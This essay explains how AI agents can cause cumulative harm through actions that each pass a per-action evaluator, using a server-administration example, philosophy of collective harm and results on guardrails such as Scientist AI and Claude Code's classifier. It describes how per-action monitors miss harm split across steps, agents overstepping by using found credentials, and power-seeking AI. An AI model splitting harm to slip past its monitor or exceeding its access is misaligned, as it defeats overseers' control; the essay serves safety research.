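# Cumulative harm from sequences of individually acceptable AI agent actions

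## AI agents and the evaluators that check their actions

An AI agent is a computer program that works on a task by taking a series of actions through tools, using the result of each action to choose the next. In most agents today, a large language model reads the task and the results so far and writes the next command, web request or file edit, which ordinary software then carries out. An agent that can repair a database can also delete one, so developers usually add a check before a command runs. The check may be a person, a fixed rule or a second model.

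An evaluator that checks an agent's actions one at a time can miss cumulative harm, where a sequence of actions does more damage than anyone would have accepted even though each action passed. The harm can build slowly, as when an agent uses up a shared resource a little at a time, or occur suddenly, when one more harmless-looking step completes a dangerous combination. An ordinary agent doing its assigned work can cause this kind of harm.

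### A month of server administration

Suppose a company that runs a web shop has an agent administer its few dozen servers for a month. The agent's task is to keep them running, up to date and within budget. It reads the monitoring data, finds a disk that is nearly full, deletes some old log files and checks the disk again. Each command it submits is an *action*. Its *trajectory* is the ordered record of these actions and their results, which may hold several thousand entries by the end of the month.

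Every command goes to an *evaluator* before it reaches a server. An evaluator is any person, program or model that judges an agent's actions and can allow or block them. In this company, it is a second program. It estimates how much harm each command may cause and compares the estimate with a *limit* that the company has set. The command runs if the estimate is below the limit. If the estimate is above the limit, the evaluator issues a *veto*, and the agent gets a refusal and has to propose something else. An action is *individually acceptable* if it stays below the limit when the evaluator judges it by itself. For example, restarting one web server at night would be individually acceptable, but wiping the order database would not.

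*OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer through its ordinary interface, includes an evaluator that receives the user's instruction, the current state of the interface and one candidate action. It labels the action as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. If the evaluator blocks the action, it sends the agent a short explanation, and the agent tries again from the same state. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar arrangement for Claude Code, the company's programming agent, in which a classifier (a model that sorts actions into permitted and forbidden) replaces a human approver. Some actions skip the classifier, including reading files and editing files inside the user's own project, since the user can review and undo those edits later.

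Designers also choose where one action ends and the next begins. The Claude Code classifier treats several commands chained on one line as a single action, and when the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier evaluates what the script does. Wrapping an operation in something that looks harmless therefore does not make it acceptable. But the classifier still treats separate commands as separate actions, and over a month of server work, related commands may run two weeks apart, each with a sensible purpose of its own.

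### Why designers separate the evaluator from the agent

An agent is poorly suited to checking its own actions, partly because it is trying to finish the task and may misjudge its own shortcuts. Anthropic describes "overeager" behaviour, in which the agent understands what the user wants but goes further than the user would approve, for example by using a password or access key that it happened to find. The company also withholds the agent's explanations from the classifier that checks its actions, because a persuasive explanation could lead the classifier to approve a bad action.

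A less obvious reason is that an agent's danger depends partly on how far into the future it cares about consequences. In this field, "caring" need not imply any feeling. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* defines a system as caring about a consequence if that consequence in some way influences its outputs. Philosopher Joe Carlsmith's essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* sets out the conditions under which an AI would seek power that nobody meant it to have. One condition is a time horizon long enough for the AI to gain the power and then use it. An agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task might benefit from breaking into other people's computers for extra processing power, but it may not have the time.

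Carlsmith's earlier *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) adds that short-sighted agents seem more likely to give up a given kind of power once they are done with it. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), a mathematical study of idealised agents, conjectures that when the far future counts almost as much as the present, the best strategies tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) uses short-sightedness as a safety feature, defining an agent that acts indefinitely but plans only a fixed number of steps ahead, so it never invests in a new capability that pays off later than that.

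A short-sighted agent may be reckless. If next month's outage has no influence on what the agent does today, it has no reason to avoid causing that outage. A server agent that plans one hour ahead could free disk space by deleting the only backups, since nothing within the hour depends on them. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* raises a related worry about systems with selfish but unambitious motives, which try to perform well only in ways that someone can check. Developers also can't simply keep every agent short-sighted, because people will want agents for long-term work such as running a factory or, in Carlsmith's example, helping a company grow over five years.

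So some designers propose getting this foresight from a separate *predictor*, which has no goals of its own. It estimates where the agent's actions lead while the agent pursues its task.

The leading example is Scientist AI, proposed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, February 2025). Its world model generates causal theories that would explain the available data, giving more weight to theories that are simple and fit the data well. Its inference machine then uses the weighted theories to answer questions with probabilities. The proposal treats agency as depending on intelligence, freedom to act in the world, and goal-directedness, which means preferring one outcome to another. Scientist AI is meant to have intelligence, very little freedom to act, and no goals. Here it serves as a *guardrail*, a fixed rule that blocks an output or action when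 its predicted harm, whether near-term or long-term, exceeds a limit. When another AI proposes an action, the system considers the plausible readings of a safety rule, estimates the probability that the action violates at least one of them, and rejects the action if that probability is above a threshold. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the current version, whose training never rewards the predictor for the later effects of its answers.

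Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give an example that fits the server agent. The agent's scaffold, the program code that holds the assigned goal and makes the plans, proposes to install a software patch. The predictor, which has no incentive to favor or oppose the patch, estimates how likely it is to fix the weakness, interrupt an essential service, or create a new weakness. A deployment layer compares these estimates with preset safety thresholds and can then allow the patch, send it to a human, or withhold it and use a safer alternative.

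Carlsmith thinks that splitting useful agency into modular pieces in this way might make agents safer. He cautions that an agent assembled from such pieces is still an agent, and that his conditions apply to the agent as a whole.

### What it can mean to judge each action alone

A good predictor would improve the company's evaluator. Whether it would stop cumulative harm depends on what else the evaluator does with one action at a time. *PASTABench* (2026), a benchmark for evaluators of agents, observes that existing designs typically process decisions independently, and that this makes it hard for them to detect risks that build up from individually benign actions. "Independently" can cover three restrictions, and a designer can lift any of them while leaving the others in place:

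- The **input restriction** concerns what the evaluator receives. It gets the proposed action and little or nothing of what came before.
- The **forecast restriction** concerns which effects count. The evaluator considers what the action does at once and ignores what follows later.
- The **decision restriction** concerns what the evaluator compares with the limit. It holds each action against the limit separately and never the sum.

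The input restriction can let harm through by itself. Suppose the company's evaluator now predicts effects months ahead and has a limit on total harm for the month, but still receives only the command under review. On the 3rd, the agent copies the customer database to a test server to try out an upgrade. The estimated harm is low because the test server is closed to the internet. On the 17th, the agent opens the test server to the internet so an outside designer can view some new pages. The estimate is low again because test servers normally hold invented data. The estimated total for the two commands is therefore low, but anyone who finds the server's address can now access the customer records. Both estimates were reasonable given the evaluator's input, but when it reviewed the second command, that input didn't show that the server held real customer data.

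In practice, this restriction varies by evaluator. The evaluator in *OSGuard* receives the current state of the interface, which would help on the 17th only if the screen happened to show what was on the test server. The Claude Code classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the results of those commands. Anthropic removed the results to keep hostile text in files or web pages from reaching the classifier, and accepts that the classifier has less information as a result. For example, if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked the job up or invented it. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) describes judgments based on fuller input, including the agent's earlier tool calls, what it observed, and how the state of the system changed. A Scientist AI predictor would need all this information supplied with each question,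 because it is designed to keep no memory between questions.

Under the forecast restriction, the evaluator can read the entire record and limit the month's total harm, but it counts only what a command does within the next few minutes. The shop's security certificates, which prove to a visitor's browser that the site is genuine, need regular renewal. The job that renews them also restarts the web servers every night, and a few customers lose their shopping baskets each time. On the 5th, the agent switches the job off, which is an immediate improvement. On the 28th, the certificates expire and browsers warn every visitor away from the shop. The evaluator has information about the certificates and adds up its estimates correctly, but its estimate for this command is zero. A predictor that looks further ahead solves the problem in this case, and Bengio and colleagues intend theirs to flag long-term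 as well as short-term harm.

Better prediction does not solve the problem that the decision restriction creates. Suppose the evaluator reads the whole record and knows the exact probability of every harm, however distant, and the company has told it to block any command whose risk exceeds a fixed limit. The agent installs several software updates a day across all the machines. Each update has a small chance of corrupting the order database beyond repair, and the evaluator allows it because that chance is below the limit. By the end of the month the agent has installed hundreds of updates, and the chance that at least one of them would destroy the orders was far higher than the company would have agreed to on the first day. The evaluator allowed them all, despite its perfect forecasts, because the rule does not count the risk of earlier updates.

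Even a perfect forecast of the risk that the first update adds would not include the risk of the later updates. The evaluator checks each of those separately, and blocking the first would not prevent them.

Strictly, *per-action evaluation* means the decision restriction, under which an evaluator judges each proposed action against its own limit and sets no limit on the actions' total effect. The 2025 guardrail has this form when it filters every proposed action against a threshold, though the 2026 version distinguishes a limit on each output from a limit on the harm of the deployed system as a whole. Claude Code keeps one running count, of vetoes, and it stops and turns to the user after three in a row or twenty in a session. This catches an agent that repeatedly proposes actions that exceed the limit, but the count includes only vetoed commands, so the updates, which all passed, did not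 add to it.

A human who approves commands one by one is also a per-action evaluator. In Claude Code's manual mode, according to Anthropic's documentation, the program stops and asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. The user may know things that no program receives, such as that the test server holds real customer data or that the certificates run out on the 28th. This knowledge loosens the input and forecast restrictions while the user is paying attention, but people tend to stop paying attention when they answer a long run of prompts. The user also still approves or rejects only one command at a time. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes moving most subscribers from these prompts to the classifier, but still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when they make high-stakes changes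 to live systems. That advice would apply to the company with the web shop, but its administrator could read every prompt carefully, judge correctly that each update is acceptable on its own, and approve all of them.

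## What makes a harm cumulative

The company has a limit on the harm from each action and an *accepted total*, the most harm it would tolerate from the whole month's work. An administrator who checks only the first limit can judge every update correctly and still approve more risk than the company wanted. A sequence of actions does *cumulative harm* when each action stays within its own limit but their total harm exceeds the accepted total.

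In symbols, let *a*₁ to *a*ₙ be the agent's actions in order. Let *h*(*a*ᵢ) be the harm of one action judged by itself, and *H* the harm of the whole sequence. Let *ℓ* be the limit on each action and *L* the accepted total. The harm is cumulative when

*h*(*a*ᵢ) ≤ *ℓ* for every *i*, but *H*(*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ) > *L*.

The total harm *H* need not equal the sum of the separate harms *h*, because two actions that are harmless on their own can do great damage together. When the outcome is uncertain, *h* and *H* stand for expected harm, the size of a possible loss multiplied by its probability.

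Somebody has to set *L*, and the economist Alfred Kahn offered a useful test in "The Tyranny of Small Decisions" (1966), an essay on how markets go wrong. In a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016), a hundred consumers each choose some option *x*, and the market responds with a large change *X*, equal to 100*x*. Kahn observes that the same consumers might have voted against *X* if offered it as a single decision. Before the first command runs on its servers, the company can likewise ask whether it would accept the month's total harm as a single decision. If it would refuse, the total is above *L*, however sensible each command looks. A less cautious company might accept the total, and then the same commands would do it no cumulative harm.

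In the examples that follow, the company allows 5 units of harm per action and accepts 50 units for the month.

### Four ways for harm to build up

Some harm is *additive*, meaning each step does a little and the amounts sum. Every time the agent restarts a web server, a few customers lose their shopping baskets, which does 2 units of harm to the shop. Forty restarts do 80 units of harm.

A *threshold* harm stays at zero until the steps reach a certain level. The shop sends its e-mail through an outside provider, which suspends any customer that sends too many automated alerts in a month. The provider keeps secret how many alerts trigger a suspension, but the number is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 1,000. The agent sends 1,000 alerts. One of them gets the account suspended, so customers stop receiving order confirmations and the shop loses 1,000 units. The alerts before it did no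 harm, and the evaluator could not have known which one would trigger the suspension.

With *erosion*, a step does no damage itself but makes later damage more likely. The shop has twenty automatic tests that catch mistakes before new code goes live. They are slow, so the agent switches them off one at a time. An outage would cost 1,000 units, and each disabled test raises the chance of one this month by 0.4 percentage points, which adds 4 units to the expected cost. With all twenty off, the chance has risen by 8 points and the expected cost by 80 units, although customers have not noticed anything yet and may never notice anything.

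The last structure is *combination*, in which the harm results only when several different steps are taken together. Copying the customer database to a closed test server might cause 1 unit of harm, and opening an empty test server to the internet might also cause 1. Doing both to the same server exposes the customers' records and causes 400. The kind of step matters more here than the number, since a hundred copies on closed servers would leave the records private.

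Real cases mix these structures, but separating them is useful because better information helps with some of the four more than others. Suppose the evaluator knew the provider's secret number and remembered every earlier command. It could veto the alert that would cause the suspension and the opening of the test server, because it would see that each causes several hundred units of harm. It would still allow all forty restarts and the removal of all twenty tests, because it would correctly calculate that no single restart or removal does more than 5 units of harm.

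### Delayed harm and hidden harm

A loss that comes late in the month is not necessarily cumulative. When the agent switched off the job that renews the shop's security certificates, the damage came more than three weeks later, but that one command caused all of it. The certificates would still have expired if the agent had run no other commands that month. A single restart, by contrast, causes a loss of 2 units if there are no other restarts.

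A harm is not cumulative just because it occurs in a long record. If command number 3,000 wipes the order database and the evaluator misses it among thousands of routine entries, the evaluator has made a mistake about that command. The command was far over the limit by itself, and the company can find it afterwards and say that it should never have run.

A cumulative harm may have no such command. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) proposes that the people who together cause a harm are the smallest group who, if they had all acted differently, would have prevented it. Applied to commands, this rule picks out a single command in the certificates case. In the case of the forty restarts, many groups fit the rule, because leaving out any fifteen restarts would have brought the total back down to 50, and nothing distinguishes one set of fifteen from another. Parfit met the same difficulty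 with five rescuers standing on a platform that needs the weight of only four.

### The argument that every step was fine

If nobody can point to a bad step, it is tempting to conclude that nothing went wrong. The reasoning goes:

1. Each step makes at most a negligible difference.
2. An act that makes at most a negligible difference is acceptable.
3. A series of acceptable acts is acceptable.
4. So the whole series is acceptable.

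The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to say which premise is false. Philosophers and economists have studied this problem for decades, mostly using a few examples that vary in how many people act.

In the first version of Parfit's best-known example, the Bad Old Days, a thousand torturers each have one victim. Each torturer turns a switch a thousand times. No single turn makes a difference that the victim can feel, but by the end the victim is in severe pain. In the second version, the Harmless Torturers, each torturer presses a button that turns every victim's switch once. The victims suffer exactly as before, but no torturer has made anyone's pain perceptibly worse.

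In Quinn's *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990), one person harms himself through a series of small choices. As *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2011) describes it, a man wears an electrical device with settings from 0 to 1,000. He cannot tell adjacent settings apart, though the high ones are excruciating. Once a week he may raise the setting by one, but he can never permanently lower it. Each increase pays $10,000, according to *What's a self-torturer to do?* (2009), an article in The Varsity on a seminar about the puzzle. One more increase always seems worth it, but at the top he has $10 million and would gladly give it all back to return to 0. Quinn thought this problem was common. He wrote that "Most of us are like him in one way or another" (quoted in Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, 2013), and his examples include one more bite of food and one more cigarette.

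Kahn's example again involves many people. The railway at Ithaca, New York, ran in all weathers, but travellers went by car, bus or plane whenever conditions were good. The railway eventually ended its passenger service for lack of income, though no traveller had ever decided that it should.

Each Harmless Torturer and each Ithaca traveller can say that the others would have gone ahead anyway, but the self-torturer and a torturer of the Bad Old Days cannot, because each performed the whole series alone. An agent that administers servers for a month also performs the whole series itself, so some difficulties of the many-person cases do not apply to it.

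### Does each step make only a negligible difference?

"Negligible" harm can mean no harm at all or very little harm. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, argues that at least one step in a harmful series must do some harm. Kagan is defending consequentialism, the view that an act is right or wrong because of its results. If every act in a disastrous series made no difference, a consequentialist would have no grounds for calling any of them wrong.

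He starts with what he calls triggering cases, which have a threshold. A butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens each time he has sold about 25, so most purchases change nothing. But a shopper who doesn't know how many chickens the butcher has sold has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 more, so the expected effect of buying one chicken is that one more chicken suffers. The size of the crate doesn't affect this result. If the butcher ordered 144 at a time, the chance would be 1 in 144 and the expected effect would still be one chicken.

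More generally, suppose *n* acts together produce a harm of size *B* and benefits of size *g*, and one unknown act among them triggers all the harm. With *B* counted as a positive amount of harm, the expected value of a single act is

(1/*n*)(*g*/*n* − *B*) + ((*n* − 1)/*n*)(*g*/*n*) = *g*/*n* − *B*/*n*.

When the series does more harm than good, *B* is larger than *g* and the result is negative. Each act is then expected to do more harm than good, even though most turn out to be harmless.

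Kagan corrects one simplification in the chicken story. A purchase makes a difference only if the day's total is an exact multiple of 25, and then every buyer makes the difference, not just the 25th. If exactly 25 people buy a chicken that day, any of them could have prevented the order by staying away. If 67 people buy one, none of them could have, because 66 purchases would also have led to two crates. A shopper who can't know the total still faces a 1 in 25 chance of making a difference. A shopper who knew that exactly 66 others were buying would have an expected effect of zero, and Kagan accepts that a consequentialist could not object to that purchase.

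The e-mail alerts have the same structure. One unknown alert in 1,000 triggers a loss of 1,000 units, so each alert has an expected loss of 1,000 ÷ 1,000 = 1 unit. If each alert also saves the staff 0.2 units of trouble, its expected value is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8, and someone who weighs losses against benefits would not send even one. The company's evaluator instead compares the expected loss of 1 with its limit of 5, so it approves all 1,000 alerts. Kagan's reply proves that the expected loss from a step is not zero. That is reason to reject the step if its benefit is smaller than the loss, but an evaluator that tolerates small losses will still approve it.

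An evaluator that learned from each harmless alert would do only a little better. Each time the account survives an alert, the evaluator could rule out one more possible secret number, so the next alert is riskier. After 800 harmless alerts, 200 possibilities remain, and alert 801 has an expected cost of 1,000 ÷ 200 = 5 units, which is still within the limit. The evaluator would first veto alert 802. At the start of the month, the chance that the shop will lose its account before that veto is 80.1 per cent.

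Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues against applying arithmetic like Kagan's to markets. He worries that stocks and waste along a real supply chain can absorb small changes in demand, so that one shopper's chance of changing anything is far below 1 in 25. That may well be right about chickens, where each shopper contributes one purchase to a huge and poorly understood total. His objection is weaker when a single agent takes all the steps and the whole series is certain to trigger the loss. The thousand alerts are sure to get the account suspended, so the individual alerts' chances of triggering the suspension must add up to 1.

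The Harmless Torturers are a harder case, because no turn of the switch seems to trigger anything. Parfit shows the difficulty with an example about relieving thirst, in which a thousand people each add a pint of water to a cart that will be shared among a thousand thirsty men. Each pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint, too little to notice. The difficulty comes from two assumptions. The first is that pain can't get better or worse unless the sufferer could notice. The second is that if one pain is at least as bad as a second, and the second at least as bad as a third, then the first is at least as bad as the third. Applied one added pint at a time, these assumptions imply that a man who drinks a full pint is in at least as much pain as one who drinks a tenth of a pint. That is false, so at least one of the assumptions must be false. Parfit rejects the first, and holds that a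 pain can become slightly worse without the sufferer being able to tell.

Kagan finds it hard to believe in imperceptible pain, and he denies that the case is possible. The victim says he is not in pain at setting 0 and says he is at setting 1,000. If every setting felt exactly like the one before it, his answer could never have changed, so at least one setting must feel different from the one before. The difference might be tiny. For example, he might report mild discomfort eleven times in a hundred instead of ten, and he might overlook the change when he compares the two settings directly. Kagan therefore considers the torture case another triggering case, with small triggers scattered along the series.

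Julia Nefsky replied in the same journal in 2011 that there can be nontriggering cases, in which "no single act serves as a trigger" (quoted in Vance 2025). In these cases, the boundary between one outcome and the next is vague, so one more act never takes us across it. Kagan had treated overfishing as a triggering case, in which some particular fish is one too many. Nefsky suggests that there may be no sharp line between a fish population that can replenish itself and one that can't.

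She also denies that a changed answer proves a changed feeling. Suppose someone raises a voltage by a billionth of a volt at a time, and a meter shows it only in whole kilovolts. Near 1 kilovolt, the display could flip at any moment. When it does, a vibration or a change in the room probably explains the timing, and the display might have flipped without the last increase. Similarly, the victim may first say "yes" at setting 600 for reasons unrelated to the increase from 599, so his answer doesn't prove that this increase hurt.

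I think Nefsky is right that Kagan's argument moves too fast here, although it doesn't follow that his conclusion is false.

 

Chappell (2013), in *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms*, defends the conclusion in two ways. In the fish case, he argues, the vagueness is in our label "healthy". The population's actual capacity to reproduce lies on a scale, and each fish taken either lowers it a little or brings a small drop nearer. In the meter case, if the vibrations of that moment are held fixed, there must be some lowest voltage at which the display would have flipped, so one of the increases did make the difference, even if it was not the latest. A commenter on his post objected that some things that matter may be vague. For example, if two people have equal claims to millions of gallons of water, fairness may require only roughly equal shares, so one extra drop would not make the division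 less fair.

Gunnemyr (2024) argues in *Making a vague difference* that the best theories of vagueness all imply, as Kagan claimed, that every such case has a threshold. But he adds that the threshold may be imperceptible, and if only perceptible differences matter morally, crossing it may not cause any morally relevant harm.

The dispute matters less to a company whose evaluator already assigns numbers to harm. If *H*ᵢ is the expected harm when the agent stops after step *i*, then step *i* adds *H*ᵢ − *H*ᵢ₋₁, and these amounts add up to the harm of the whole series. If 1,000 steps do 1,000 units of harm, the average step adds 1 unit, so the steps can't all add zero. But they can all add very little, which is enough for the first premise if "negligible" means small.

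### Is a negligible act always acceptable?

It is easier to justify calling an act acceptable when it has no effect than when it has a small one. Using "negligible" for both makes the argument look stronger than it is. An evaluator with a limit of 5 units relies on the less secure claim, that an act with a small effect is acceptable.

Parfit rejects the view that an act can't be wrong because of its effects on other people if those effects are trivial or imperceptible. Similarly, he argues that engineers can't ignore small chances when they will run the same risk a million times. He proposes that an act which harms no one can be wrong if it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. In his Harmless Torturers case, the torturers would cause suffering if enough of them pressed the button, and the most suffering if they all did. Parfit concludes that each torturer is wrong to press if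 he knows this and believes that enough of the others will press.

In *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, Nefsky asks what puts a person in the set of people whose acts together cause a harm. A torturer can say that his own button press doesn't belong among those acts because it made no difference. Parfit wrote further principles to settle who belongs, but Nefsky notes that he later admitted they leave out the acts he wanted to include. She also considers the philosopher Christopher Kutz's view that people who intend to do their part in a joint project share authorship of what the group does. That might cover the torturers, but it doesn't cover drivers who pollute a city, because they have no joint project. Nefsky's own solution, in her dissertation *The Morality of Collective Harm*, is that an act can help to bring about an outcome without making a difference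 to it.

A single agent can't use the torturer's excuse, because its trajectory shows that it ran all forty restarts. But Parfit's principle is hard to apply for an evaluator that has to rule on each command as it arrives, because whether the first restart belongs to a harmful set depends on how many more follow. If the agent stops after ten, the month's restarts total 20 units and none of them belongs to a harmful set.

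Parfit's Single Torturer case shows the same dependence. One morning only one torturer comes to work, and the victims are already in fairly severe pain from natural causes. He presses the button once, which has the same effect as the 501st turn of the switches on an ordinary day, but no one else is adding to the pain. Parfit is inclined to think the man acts wrongly, and he reports that many people disagree. Those people would judge the same button press, with the same effect, differently depending on whether other torturers were adding to the pain. An evaluator that receives only the button press has no basis for that distinction.

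### Do acceptable acts make an acceptable series?

For one actor, a simpler solution is to accept each small step but deny that a series of acceptable steps must be acceptable. Parfit explains the Bad Old Days in this way, arguing that each torturer acts wrongly because his thousand turns together inflict severe pain. No single turn has to be wrong. Similarly, each of the forty restarts counts for 2 units, which is under the limit of 5, but together they total 80, which is over the limit of 50. A limit of 5 per step guarantees a total below 50 only if something also limits the number of steps. Kahn's consumers could likewise endorse each small choice and still reject the combined result.

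The self-torturer shows why this is hard to act on. At every setting he prefers going up one more step to stopping, yet he prefers setting 0 to setting 1,000. Because his preferences are circular, he can't find the best stopping point by comparing neighbouring settings. Kagan's argument doesn't solve this problem, because even if some steps hurt perceptibly, a slight increase in pain may still seem worth $10,000.

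Quinn answered that the self-torturer should choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it. *The Real Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* explains why this conflicts with the standard theory of rational choice. When he reaches the chosen setting, he still prefers the next one, which is still available, and under that theory he may not pass up something he prefers all things considered. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, therefore examines when it is rational to revise an earlier intention.

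The company faces a version of this after the twenty-fifth restart, when the month's harm has reached 50 units. The twenty-sixth would add 2 units, like all the others, and might fix a real fault. Compared only with leaving the fault alone, it may well be worth doing. If the evaluator refuses it, the reason has to be the total, because the command is otherwise the same as the one it approved the day before.

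## Why a limit on each action does not limit the total

Suppose each of the shop's software updates has a 0.1 per cent chance of destroying the order database, which is just within the evaluator's limit. Suppose also that the risks are independent, so one update's failure doesn't change the chance that another will fail. The database survives one update with probability 0.999, two with probability 0.999 × 0.999, and 1,000 with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, which is about 0.37. An agent that installs 1,000 updates therefore has a 63 per cent chance of destroying the database, although no command exceeds the limit.

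If each of *n* independent actions carries a risk *e*, the total risk is

1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ.

While the total is small, it is close to *n* × *e*. A company that wants to keep the total at 1 per cent can solve the formula for *e*, and the answer shrinks as the number of actions grows:

| Number of actions | Total risk at 0.1% per action | Risk per action that keeps the total at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
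| 100 | 9.5% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.001% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 0.0001% |

The limit of 0.1 per cent was strict enough for ten updates. For 1,000 it is a hundred times too loose.

Real updates are rarely independent. They may come from the same supplier and share a flaw, so that either all of them corrupt the database or none does. The total risk of 1,000 such updates is still only 0.1 per cent. At the other extreme, exactly one of the 1,000 is faulty and nobody knows which. Each update again has a risk of 0.1 per cent, but an agent that installs them all is certain to corrupt the database.

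The *union bound* covers every case between these extremes. The probability of at least one of several events is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities, however the events depend on one another. A limit of 0.001 per cent on each update therefore keeps the total risk for 1,000 updates at or below 1 per cent. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026), a method for controlling the risk of agents that use tools, combines unequal risks by multiplying the chances of getting through each step safely. The resulting total risk always lies between the largest single risk and the sum of the risks, so a dangerous total can come from one severe step or several moderate ones.

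*ToolChain-CRC* sets its limit from a sample of complete past trajectories. It measures the loss from each trajectory as a single figure, so the actions within it may depend on one another in any way. The guarantee holds only if the next trajectory is statistically similar to the sample. A company that calibrated its evaluator on quiet months could not rely on the guarantee during a migration to new servers.

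These calculations need a value for *n*, which a limit on each action does not provide. In *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, Osogami (2025) proposes that regulators limit the number of actions directly. Developers would tell a regulator which actions an agent may take, how many it may take in a row before a human steps in, and what evidence shows that shorter runs are safe. If experience shows that all runs of up to *T* − 1 actions carry very low risk, the agent may take *T*. Osogami is concerned with human extinction, for which nobody can list the warning signs to monitor, and he argues that counting actions is at least feasible. He accepts that the length of a run is not a direct measure of risk. It is a poor measure for a server agent, since deleting a thousand old log files may do less harm than making three changes to the order database.

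### A guardrail that knew the true risk

Better prediction may not remove the need for a count. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that included a guardrail with perfect knowledge of each action's risk.

Their agent plays a slot machine with ten levers. The agent knows each lever's ten yes-or-no features but not which of them raise the payout. It learns this from the payouts, which vary randomly around each lever's average. If a payout exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the episode ends. The threshold is roughly the average payout expected from the best lever, so the levers with the highest average payouts are also the most likely to cause an explosion. An episode lasts at most 25 pulls. Before each pull, a guardrail estimates each lever's chance of causing an explosion and forbids any lever whose chance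 exceeds a limit *C*. If it forbids all ten, the episode ends.

The researchers compared four guardrails over 10,000 episodes. The "cheating" guardrail uses the true probability of an explosion. Another averages the predictions of all 1,024 possible hidden patterns, giving more weight to those that fit the payouts so far. The other two are more cautious and rely on the paper's main theoretical results.

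These results concern a predictor that has several plausible theories and does not know which is true. The paper compares it to a committee of equally wise people, one of whom has the correct theory. If that person is in the minority, averaging the committee's predictions could hide a serious danger. Using the highest prediction of harm avoids this, because it can never be lower than the correct member's. But a single absurd theory could then block every action, so the predictor has to leave out implausible theories.

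The simpler cautious guardrail uses the harm estimate from the theory with the highest product of plausibility and predicted harm. Given enough independent observations from an unchanging source, that estimate is at least as high as the true risk. An agent's observations don't meet this condition, because they depend on its earlier choices. The other cautious guardrail therefore ranks the theories by plausibility. It keeps each one that holds at least a set fraction of the combined weight of itself and all the theories above it, and uses the highest harm estimate among those. If the fraction is smaller than *δ* times the true theory's starting weight, then with probability at least 1 − *δ* the estimate never falls below the true risk. In the slot-machine experiment, every pattern starts with a weight of 1/1,024, so 95 per cent confidence requires a fraction below about 0.00005.

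The chance of an explosion builds up over a long run, because the guardrail compares each pull with *C* and does not account for earlier pulls. The chance that the guardrail underestimates a risk at any step does not build up in this way, because *δ* covers the whole run.

The cheating guardrail had almost no explosions when *C* was small enough, but it had many at *C* = 0.1, even though it had the exact risk of every pull. If every pull had a 10 per cent risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 pulls would be 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93 per cent. Keeping that chance to 1 per cent would require a limit of about 0.04 per cent per pull.

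The averaging guardrail followed the same pattern, with no explosions at small values of *C* and frequent explosions at larger ones, and the agent generally earned less with it than with the cheating guardrail. The second cautious guardrail's effect depended heavily on its fraction. When the fraction was very low, the guardrail forbade almost everything, so the agent rarely exploded and earned little, even when *C* was large. The guardrail rarely intervened when the fraction was high. The extra risk increased reward up to a point, but at *C* = 0.1 explosions came so early that the agent began to lose reward.

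The cheating guardrail fails for the same reason as the evaluator that forecast every update's risk perfectly, even though a slot machine with ten levers is very different from a company's servers.

### Two limits in the Scientist AI proposal

The later Scientist AI paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, has separate limits for a single output and for the whole deployment. Both use *log-odds*. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a probability of 20 per cent gives odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds:

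log-odds(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

Adding 0.1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 1.105, which takes a probability of 50 per cent to 52.5 per cent and a probability of one in a million to about 1.1 in a million. This scale is useful for rare disasters because a rise from one in a million to one in a thousand adds less than 0.1 percentage points to the probability but 6.9 to the log-odds.

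The limit on a single output is *α*. Before the system releases an answer, the predictor estimates the probability of a harmful event the designers specified, both if the system releases the answer and if it doesn't. If releasing it would raise the log-odds of the event by *α* or more, the guardrail withholds the answer. The limit on the whole deployment, *A*<sub>safe</sub>, applies to the difference between running the system with its guardrail and running a system that withholds every answer.

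Suppose the harmful event starts with a probability of one in a million, *α* is slightly above 0.1, and the system releases 100 answers that each raise the log-odds by 0.1. If we assume for simplicity that the increases add, they raise the log-odds by 10, which multiplies the odds by *e*¹⁰, or about 22,000. The probability of the event is now about 2.2 per cent, although every answer stayed below the limit *α*. To keep the final probability below one in 100,000, the designers would need an *A*<sub>safe</sub> of about 2.3, which 23 such answers would use up.

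The total risk can exceed the sum of the increases measured for each answer. Suppose either of two answers would be enough to cause the disaster. When the predictor evaluates one, it leaves the rule for releasing the other unchanged. Withholding either answer alone would not prevent the disaster, because the other would still be released. Each answer therefore appears to add no risk, so multiplying *α* by the number of answers would not give a safe upper limit on the total.

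Bengio and colleagues assume the total limit separately instead of deriving it from *α*. Their assumption, "guardrail adequacy", is that a system guarded by an ideal predictor stays within *A*<sub>safe</sub> over the whole deployment. They state that this does not follow from the rule for single answers, because many individually acceptable answers could combine into a larger effect. Designers would have to check or assume it for each kind of harm and each way of deploying the system.

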